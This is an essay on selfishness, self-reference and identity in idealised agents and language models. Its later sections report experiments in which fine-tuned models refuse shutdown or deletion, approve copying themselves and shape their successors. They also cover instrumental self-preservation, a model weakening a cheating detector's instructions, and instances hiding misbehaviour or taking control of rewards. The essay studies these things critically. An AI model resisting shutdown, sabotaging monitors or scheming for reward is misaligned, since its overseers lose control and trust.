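A *perception-based* agent computes the value of an outcome from its own perceptions. The usual model is AIXI, an idealised learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI receives a reward signal with each observation and tries to maximise its total reward. It needs no description of itself, because it receives only its own rewards. One commenter on Dai's post thinks this fully explains human selfishness, since people feel only their own pleasures and pains. In the commenter's view, the mystery is why people would care about anyone else's.

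A *fixed-description* agent ranks whole worlds, and its ranking never changes. Its programmer writes a detailed description of the agent into its goal at the start. For example, the goal might rank worlds higher when the machine with a certain serial number is doing well. Dai thinks humans can't begin this way, since nobody is born with such a description of themselves.

A *narrowing* agent also ranks whole worlds, but its ranking changes as it learns. At first it cares about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. If there are 1,024 agents and each observation halves the number it cares about, it cares only about itself after ten observations. Two exact copies with the same history would keep caring about each other until one observed something the other didn't.

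The perception-based design produces a rather narrow kind of selfishness. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes agents that value observations for their own sake, such as a robot that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality. A music lover with this kind of goal would be just as happy with false signals as with a concert. But behaviour seldom shows which kind of goal an agent has. If Alice refuses to enter the virtual reality, she may value the real world, or she may value only observations and intensely dislike the observation of going in. Both explanations fit her behaviour, though the second is more complicated.

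### The copy test

Dai proposes a test for a selfish agent. A laboratory will copy the agent, and one of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Suppose the agent thinks it has an even chance of becoming either copy.

| | Chooser keeps 1 unit | Chooser gives the other copy 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent before copying | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 2 = 1 |
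| Value to the chooser afterwards | 1 | 0 |

Before copying, a perception-based agent wants the chooser to be generous. Afterwards, the chooser receives only its own pleasure, so it keeps the single unit. Reading the halves as shares of concern, as in the caring measure, gives the same numbers. If the agent could rewrite its program before copying, it would make itself value both copies equally. This would raise its prospects from 0.5 to 1, so it should be willing to give up as much as half a unit for the change.

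A narrowing agent faces the same conflict. Until the laboratory copies it, it counts its future copies fully because they share all its observations, so it values the options at 1 and 2. But the chooser has seen the offer and the other copy hasn't, so the chooser stops counting the other copy and values the options at 1 and 0.

A fixed-description agent's choice depends on whom the description fits. If the description fits both copies, giving is worth 2 and keeping is worth 1, both before and after copying. If it fits only the copy in the original body, that copy should keep the unit when it chooses, and the new copy should give the unit when it chooses. The agent wants this before copying, and both copies still want it afterwards, so the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. However, the new copy then acts for another machine's benefit, which is not what people usually mean by selfish.

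The conflict between copies resembles a conflict within one person. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of people who repeatedly snooze their alarms because their preferences between now and later change as the time approaches. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy also makes this comparison. She accepts that people may really have such conflicting values, but thinks a rational agent would commit itself in advance to caring about its copies. That advice is useful to an agent that knows it will be copied. The chooser has made no such commitment, so it does not miscalculate by keeping its unit.

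### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes a more unusual test in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over $100 after tails. If it lands tails, Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the $100. You learn of the arrangement only after the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

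| | Refusing | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the policy before the toss | $0 | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 |
| Value of the act after tails | $0 | −$100 |

A perception-based agent that learns the coin landed tails rules out every possibility in which it landed heads, so it keeps its money. Dai illustrates this with a simplified AIXI that considers only two environments, one for each result. Before the toss, the same agent would have preferred to be one that pays.

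A narrowing agent refuses for a different reason. In Dai's version, it still gives each result a probability of ½, but once it has seen tails, it no longer cares about any version of itself that saw heads. Paying is therefore worth ½ × 0 × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = −$50, less than the $0 it gets by refusing.

Dai combines the fixed-description design with *updateless decision theory*, which he also proposed. An agent that follows this theory does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. It pays after tails, because paying was the better policy before the toss and its goal hasn't changed since.

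Unlike the copy test, this test doesn't isolate selfishness. Suppose an agent wants money only for a children's hospital and revises its beliefs in the ordinary way. After tails, paying would cost the hospital $100 and bring it nothing, so this agent refuses too, although in advance it would have chosen a policy of paying. But it passes the copy test if the units are donations, since 2 is more than 1 whoever is choosing. One commenter complained that Dai seemed to use "selfish" to mean something like "not caring about counterfactuals". Dai replied that he meant this as a possible explanation of selfishness, not a definition.

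Whether an agent should rewrite itself into one that pays is also debatable, because the answer depends on which deals it expects to face. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* the chance of meeting Omega, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about a third. Other commenters answered that an agent has no reason to expect No-mega once it has met Omega.

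*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent game that needs no such being. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar every time she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at ½ and she loses only 25 cents, but this requires her to hide low cards even though showing one would save her the 25 cents.

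### Freezing a selfish goal, or rewinding it

A narrowing agent can foresee that its next observation will change whom it cares about. This change is for the worse according to its current goal, just as it would be if the laboratory caused it by tampering with the agent's program. Dai expects such an agent to turn itself into a fixed-goal agent with a permanent copy of its current values.

If an agent can freeze its goal, whom it cares about afterwards depends on when it does so. Suppose a laboratory copies the agent on Tuesday. If the agent freezes its goal on Monday, it will always care about both copies, because both share everything it had observed by then. If one copy freezes its goal on Wednesday, after the two have had different experiences, it will care only about itself. An agent that froze its goal before observing anything would care about everyone forever. Wanting to protect its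 present values can therefore preserve any degree of selfishness, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one degree to another.

Dai suggests that people may have begun as perception-based or narrowing agents and then changed themselves into something like fixed-description agents. But people also judge their values by philosophical reflection, which these models leave out. A person might decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and try to return to their earlier values. Someone who fully returned to them would no longer be selfish. Returning needs a further argument, though, since an agent whose concern has already narrowed has no wish to widen it again. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their current values, return to earlier ones or live with the inconsistency, and he concludes that selfishness may pose as many philosophical problems as altruism.

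Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas real agents think of new possibilities as they go. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

### A goal that refers by location

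Nesov disputes Dai's starting point, that an agent needs a description of itself to value itself. He compares a selfish goal to a file offset, a number that marks a position in a computer's stored data. The number 4,096 in my computer's memory leads to a certain piece of my data. If I copy the number to your computer, it leads to something else, but if I carry my whole computer into another room, it still leads to the same data. A goal can likewise be about whichever individual it is in. A newborn could have such a goal without knowing anything about itself.

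This is how Kaplan's rule for "I" works, and it explains how one inherited mechanism could give every person a different beneficiary. It also implies that exact copies can have conflicting goals. Ash and Birch, the two copies with one ticket between them, could both store the goal "Let the one who has this goal do well". Each agent's goal is about that agent, so they rank the outcomes in opposite ways even though their programs are identical. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares such copies to nationalists in different countries who all believe "my country right or wrong". Their beliefs would no longer look alike if each named the country instead of saying "my country".

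An agent that wanted to prevent the conflict could make this replacement in its own goal before the laboratory copied it, so that both copies would have the same beneficiary. But the agent would have to decide what to write, and it couldn't determine that from its location tonight. If it wrote "the body now in Room 12", both copies would serve that body, and if it wrote "whatever continues this program", both would serve the pair.

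### Why AIXI can't find itself

AIXI never has to make this choice. At each step it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that don't fit what it has seen. It gives each remaining program *q* a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program two bits shorter counts four times as much. A sequence of actions then has the value

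**V = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward if *q* is producing the rewards),**

with the sum running over the remaining programs. In the full theory, AIXI can also adjust its later actions to what it observes on the way. Nothing in the calculation stands for AIXI. It doesn't need to know who gets the rewards, just as Perry didn't need an inner word for himself to reach for his beer.

AIXI has trouble representing itself as one of the things in its world, because all its hypotheses are computer programs and no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly. A commenter on Dai's post, who credits the point to Daniel Dewey, concludes that AIXI can't find itself in the universe or understand what a copy of itself is. If Omega ran a copy of AIXI to predict its decisions, every model AIXI had of that copy would be wrong. Simplified versions of AIXI that a computer could run have a similar problem,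 since they would have to be exponentially larger than they are to model themselves.

Nesov objected that AIXI only defines a strategy, and that we needn't interpret its programs as models of a world with AIXI in it. The commenter admitted oversimplifying. Demski and Garrabrant likewise warn against saying that AIXI assumes the world is computable, because its predictions can't do much worse than those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. AIXI might therefore predict its next reward well without modeling itself.

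But AIXI has no model of itself, so it can't respond to the copy test as Dai's egoist does. To want to rewrite its own program, an agent must represent that program as something in the world that it could change. AIXI's definition assumes that it will always choose by the same formula. Dai's claim that perception-based agents would rewrite themselves is more plausible for agents that share AIXI's kind of goal but model themselves as part of the world.

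Demski and Garrabrant call an agent *embedded* if it is part of the environment it is trying to change. Their example is Emmy, whom they contrast with Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it. Emmy is smaller than her environment, is made of the same sort of parts, and can reason about herself and improve herself. The environment may also contain copies of her, and she might think that she controls what they do as well as what she does, depending on what she counts as herself.

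A variation on the copy test shows how that boundary can affect a selfish choice without changing whose welfare the agent counts. Suppose the laboratory offers *both* copies the choice at once, and each cares only about itself. If a copy thinks it controls only its own decision, it should keep its unit, which leaves it 1 unit better off whatever the other does. If it thinks that an exact copy is bound to choose as it does, it compares both keeping, which gives it 1 unit, with both giving, which gives it 2, so it should give. In Dai's version only one copy has a choice, so the chooser can't gain by treating the other's decision as its own.

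The unsolved problems that Demski and Garrabrant list include how an agent should fit a model of itself into its model of the world, and how it should reason about the number of copies of itself. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* has to assume a boundary between agent and environment, which the post acknowledges doesn't exist in reality. It isn't clear what an agent would do if it discovered this, though humans kept acting after they learned that they were made of atoms.

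### What selfish copies would pay

Armstrong found that a selfish agent's choices can depend on how it defines selfishness. In one of his examples, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one agent after heads, or two identical agents in separate rooms after tails. Each agent can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong calls the two possible agents Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and each is equally likely to be the one created after heads. The table gives the value of buying at price *x* for a selfish Sleeping Beauty, assuming that identical agents make the same decision.

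| Outcome | Chance | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | ½ − ¾*x* | ½ − *x* |
| Highest price worth paying | | £⅔ | £½ |

At 60p, the physically selfish agent should buy the coupon and the psychologically selfish agent should not. Neither cares about the other agent after tails. They differ only over a world where a psychologically identical agent exists in a different body. The psychologically selfish agent counts that agent's loss as its own, while the physically selfish agent ignores it.

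Armstrong says selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. The copy test provides one such motive. He also thinks we should infer an agent's concept of identity from its preferences, instead of deriving its preferences from a theory of identity. This approach suits a theory of decisions, but without some restriction it would make a generous agent identical to everyone it cared about. It would also imply that the animalist that bought a concert ticket for whoever received its cerebrum was wrong to think it was providing for someone else.

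In Kosoy's model, the agents are robots that can multiply. Each robot's history of states and actions determines how much reward it has had, with later rewards counting for less. The model measures how well a way of behaving serves a robot by the expected reward of one robot picked at random from a late stage of the population.

Under this measure, a lucky robot can gain by copying itself. Suppose 100 robots each buy a lottery ticket, and one wins a prize worth 100 units. A robot picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being the winner, so its expected reward is 1. If the winner then makes 98 copies of itself, each with the win in its history, there are 99 winners and 99 losers, and the expected reward rises to 50 even though no more prizes have been won. On the caring measure, the copies would share the winner's weight, and the value would stay at 1. A designer who wants a robot to be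 selfish therefore still has to decide whether more copies of a well-rewarded robot make its future better.

### Staying in existence for the sake of something else

An agent can protect itself without any of these designs. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that agents with very different goals would tend to keep themselves running, because an agent that no longer exists can't work towards its goal. They would tend to resist changes to their goals for the same reason. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of an agent that wants as much human approval as possible over time. It would avoid shutdown to collect approval later, even if it didn't value its own existence.

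This kind of self-preservation requires that something keep pursuing the goal, but it needn't be the same agent. Armstrong calls agents devoted to a cause in this way *non-indexical*, and the goals of their copies don't conflict. If the units in the copy test were catalogued manuscripts, the agent that cares only about its library catalogue would choose 2 over 1 both before and after copying.

The cataloguer should also welcome a replacement that has the same goal and a better chance of finishing the work. But it should resist if the laboratory proposes to keep it running and replace its goal with a passion for chess. A selfish music lover that identifies its future self by its body should refuse to be replaced, but it can accept a passion for chess if it will enjoy chess as much as it would have enjoyed concerts.

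## What language models take "I" to refer to

The music lover could identify its future self by its body because it had only one. A language model has no close equivalent. Its developer trains a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and runs them on many machines at once, so thousands of people can hold separate conversations with the same model at the same time. If the agent with the 100 credits is a language model, it has to work out what "I" refers to now before it can identify its future self.

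### Five candidates

Kaplan's rule makes "I" refer to the agent of the context, but here several things could be that agent. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, consider five:

- the *weights*, which any number of machines can run;
- the *instance*, which is one running process and the conversation it is handling;
- the *family*, which is the whole series of past and future versions;
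- the *goal* that the model is working towards;
- the *preferences*, or stable dispositions, that the model has.

A person's body, memories and aims normally stay together, so people seldom have to choose which of these "I" refers to. The equivalent parts of a model can easily be separated. If the developer deletes every copy of one version's weights, the model family loses a member, but another system can still pursue that version's goal. Hao and Ho point out that developers leave the choice open. OpenAI's rules for its models forbid self-preservation as an end in itself but don't specify which self this covers. Anthropic describes its model Claude as a character that controls the output of a network, which can also produce other characters, and treats the relation between the character and the network as an open question.

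In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit compares instances of a language model to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees that grow from one root system. Cutting down one tree leaves the others standing, but by some estimates Pando is the largest single organism on Earth. We can likewise count each conversation as an individual, or count all conversations with the same weights as one. Kulveit warns that people who assume a human kind of individuality may overestimate how stable a model's aims are and underestimate how readily separate instances might cooperate. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand knows too much about the other. Developers who set two instances of one model against each other might get a similarly staged contest.

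In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether it has a genuine mind. He identifies it with a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that he compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even though machines around the world run it. On this view, a user who opens a new conversation talks to a new quasi-agent, even if the weights are the same. Chalmers also draws a parallel with *Severance*, a television series in which a procedure separates employees' memories of work from their memories of home.

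Chalmers's account resembles Locke's in making memory the link. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that it concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology. But even if Chalmers is right about what we are talking to, the system might represent "I" as referring to something else. *The Artificial Self*, by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026), reports that different models tend towards different identities, and that people's expectations about a model's identity can influence it even through a conversation that seems unrelated. If a model's self-conception is so easy to influence, researchers can change it deliberately and see what else changes.

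### Training a model on a definition of itself

Hao and Ho did this with five models whose weights are public. They trained each model further in five separate versions, one for each candidate, which produced 25 variants. Each variant learned from 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asks about identity and the assistant answers from a definition. Under the definition for weights, for example, "I" refers to one particular set of trained numbers, includes anything with the same numbers, and ends when those numbers no longer exist anywhere. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements, which another model checked for in every answer, so the variants had no examples of self-protection to copy.

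In the main test, the researchers told a variant that its operators proposed to end one of the five referents. For example, the operators might replace its weights and delete every copy of the old ones, or replace its goal with another. The researchers also told the variant that the replacement would work just as well and that the decision was up to the variant. Hao and Ho report that training raised refusals to end the trained referent by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the instance, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences.

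They present these as increases over the untrained models, but the rates they list for each model don't support this. The table averages those rates over the five models.

| What the proposal would end | Untrained models refuse | Variants that identify with it refuse | The other four kinds of variant refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
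| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The untrained models refused to have their preferences replaced 97 per cent of the time, so a rise of 24 points was impossible. The reported figures are much closer to the gaps between the last two columns, which suggests that Hao and Ho compared each kind of variant with the other four rather than with the untrained models. Compared with the untrained models, refusals rose by about 18 points for weights, 32 for the instance and 43 for the family, stayed level for the goal and fell by 6 for preferences. These differences are also uncertain, because one untrained model declined to answer most of the questions. It reached a decision about its weights only 9 times out of 64.

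Comparing the variants is still informative, because they all had the same amount of training and differed only in the definition they learned. Models that had learned to identify with their weights were about three times as likely to protect them as models that had learned to identify with something else. When the researchers asked which features a second deployment should inherit, the variants that identified with their weights also put the weights first in 90 per cent of answers, compared with 5 per cent for the untrained models.

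The definition mattered much less for goals. Variants that identified with a running process refused to have their goal replaced 85 per cent of the time, more often than the variants that had learned "I am my goal". Hao and Ho also trained a sixth kind of variant, which identified with its weights together with its tools and memory. By its definition, it too would end when the weights no longer existed anywhere. Yet it refused to let the operators delete them only 45 per cent of the time, less often than the untrained models did. A model can therefore learn that an event would end it without becoming more likely to refuse to allow it. Hao and Ho suggest that this variant treated the weights as one component among several.

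### Copies and substitutes

Four of the five definitions allow a model to be in several places at once. The instance definition does not, because a second process running the same conversation would be a different individual. To see whether the variants reached the conclusions their definitions imply, Hao and Ho told them about another deployment with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, and asked whether they were that deployment too. Hao and Ho then asked whether the operators could shut the variant down and give its work to a substitute, and whether the operators could copy a deployment that didn't need a copy.

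| Trained referent | Calls an exact copy itself | Accepts an exact copy as its substitute | Accepts an unrelated model as its substitute | Approves a copy of itself | Approves a copy of an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 0% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 19% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
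| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 25% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 13% |

The variants that identified with their weights usually refused to let the operators delete every copy, but they usually accepted deletion if an exact copy would remain. An agent with Lewis's weak wish, that at least one of us survive, would choose the same way. The instance variants nearly always refused both substitutes, since their process would end either way. So the definitions affected how the variants judged a replacement, much as a tracing relation would.

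The figure for the family variants understates how closely they identified with the copy. When they denied being the copy, they usually said that both deployments were parts of one larger self. The goal variants' high approval of a substitute is hard to interpret as self-concern. If "I" refers to a goal, whoever pursues that goal counts as my future self, but the library cataloguer would accept the same substitute without caring about itself.

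Approval of copying goes beyond the weak wish, on which a second survivor adds nothing, and looks more like the rule that gives every successor a full weight of 1. Hao and Ho consider it their most important result for safety, since nobody had taught the variants that more copies would be better. But the evidence is mixed. One of the five models, Gemma, approved a copy of itself 69 per cent of the time before training, but only 3 to 12 per cent after learning one of the four definitions that allow copies. Training also made the variants readier to approve copies of unrelated models, so part of the rise was not specific to copies of themselves.

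### Building a successor

In another set of questions, the model had built a more capable successor that would replace it. It could train the successor to see itself as the old model's continuation, to put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or to follow the operator. Untrained models chose the operator 96 per cent of the time. The variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation in 48, 44 and 43 per cent of answers. Those that identified with their weights or instance chose it in only 11 and 10 per cent, as one would expect, because the successor would have new weights and run as a new process.

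Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction, but the operator in their scenario gives no instruction about it and leaves the decision to the model. The variants that chose continuation were free to do so, which is less alarming than if they had disobeyed.

When the variants could adjust the successor's training examples, they gave extra weight to their own self-conception in 67 to 88 per cent of answers. Even the instance variants did this 69 per cent of the time, although no successor could be the same process. They may have been passing on what they had learned was true about identity rather than trying to survive.

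Hao and Ho tried to separate these motives. They let each variant decide whether its successor would have the same family, goal or preferences as itself, and whether the successor would learn to identify with them. The variants kept what they identified with in at least 94 per cent of answers, and hardly ever taught the self-conception to a successor that lacked it. Hao and Ho conclude that the variants were trying to continue themselves. But the untrained models made nearly the same choices about preferences. Hao and Ho also asked three of the models about the successor of an unrelated deployment, and the trained variants chose almost as they had for their own. A selfish model would have no reason to preserve an unrelated deployment's preferences, so a general tendency to leave things as they are explains these answers at least as well.

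In every test, the model chose between fixed options in a single message, and another language model classified its answer. Hao and Ho trained each variant once, with one random seed, and don't know how long the effects would last under further training. None of the variants had tools or access to its own weights. A model that declines a proposal in such a test has stated a preference, but it may or may not try to prevent a real deletion.

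### Whether each instance wants its own success

A system's description of itself may also differ from the self its goals concern. The Tibetan monastics denied having a lasting self but were very afraid of losing it, and a model might describe itself as its weights while pursuing a goal that concerns only the present conversation. To find out whom its goals benefit, we need to know what its training rewarded.

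In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task, called *episodes*, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Suppose this produces a model that wants reward for its own sake. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes two goals such a model might have. The model might want reward only for the current episode, which makes the goal indexical because each instance wants its own success. Or it might want reward for everything that shares its weights, a goal that all the instances have in common. Instances with the indexical goal can conflict even though they are exact copies, as Ash and Birch did.

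The difference matters because a model that cares about reward for all its instances, unlike one that cares only about the current episode, has a reason to hide bad behaviour so that its developer will deploy it later. Its instances might also cooperate to take control of their own rewards.

There are arguments for expecting either goal. Models first learn from human writing, which usually refers to an AI in the singular by its model's name, and developers then train a consistent character across all conversations. Both could lead a model to think of itself as something larger than an episode. But later training may work against this when instances interact. Suppose two instances work on different parts of one program, and the first can either gain 1 point on its own part or help the second gain 2, as in the copy test. If the developer scores each part separately, training rewards the first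 instance for taking the 1 point, and so favours the indexical goal.

Meinke, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that training several agents together has this effect, but he thinks another kind of training has the opposite effect. An agent with a long task may delegate parts of it to copies of itself, or may have to continue from a summary when its conversation grows too long to process. In both cases it does better if it treats the other instances as working toward the same goal. If the developer scores only the finished program, the first instance should give up its 1 point for the other's 2. Meinke expects that developers currently do much more of this kind of training than of the kind in which agents compete.

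Much of this disagreement depends on how developers assign credit. When a model delegates to copies of itself, rewarding them for the whole task favours a shared goal, while scoring each copy on its own part favours an indexical one. If developers use both methods on the same model, the outcome might depend on which came first, or the model might treat other instances differently in different situations.

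The direct evidence is slight. In one experiment, researchers asked a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks to write instructions for a system that would detect cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the instructions subtly, although nobody would use the system on its current episode. Meinke takes this as mild evidence that the model valued reward for future instances. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* counts it as weak evidence, because the researchers had built the model specifically to show cheating. The post adds that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about the end of a conversation, which suggests that it partly identifies with the instance. But this is evidence about how the model describes itself, and such a self-description could occur with either on-episode or beyond-episode goals.

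Assuming that a near-future model seeks reward at all, the post tentatively gives a 55 per cent chance that its goal is indexical and a 45 per cent chance that it is shared. It argues that the two goals are so similar that changing the model's idea of itself might be enough to turn one into the other. If so, a few hundred dialogues about identity might change whose reward a model seeks. Hao and Ho's variants are well suited to testing this, but their tests didn't include a choice between an instance's own reward and another's.

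### Counting agents by what they want

Lawyers may need to tell AI systems apart, regardless of what those systems call themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other models, and together they break into a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the agent and its copies are one culprit or eighteen.

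Arbel and colleagues call it "thin" identity when each action is traced to a human who can take responsibility. This is enough for some purposes, but users can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do, so they think the law must also be able to deter the agents themselves. A penalty deters an agent only if it sets back one of the agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Models, instances and conversations don't reliably form such units, because copies can share all their goals or compete with one another.

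Whether the eighteen copies have indexical goals affects how many agents they count as. If they share one goal, confiscating the computing power that one copy uses gives the others a reason to behave. If each copy wants only its own success, there are eighteen agents, and a penalty on one does not set back the others' goals.

Since nobody can observe these goals directly, Arbel and colleagues would let the units form on their own. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems. The company would hold the money and computing power its managers need, so the managers would have reason to share control only with systems that share their goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and disappear, and the surviving companies would tend to behave like single agents. The proposal depends on managers being able to tell what goals other systems have,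 but a system seeking control would have good reason to misrepresent its own.

If an agent stayed the same agent only while its goals stayed the same, a system could escape a penalty by changing its goals after the offence. The company also avoids this problem, because it still owes its debts when its managers' goals change. But a manager with a selfish goal couldn't infer from the company's survival that the manager would still be there to benefit.
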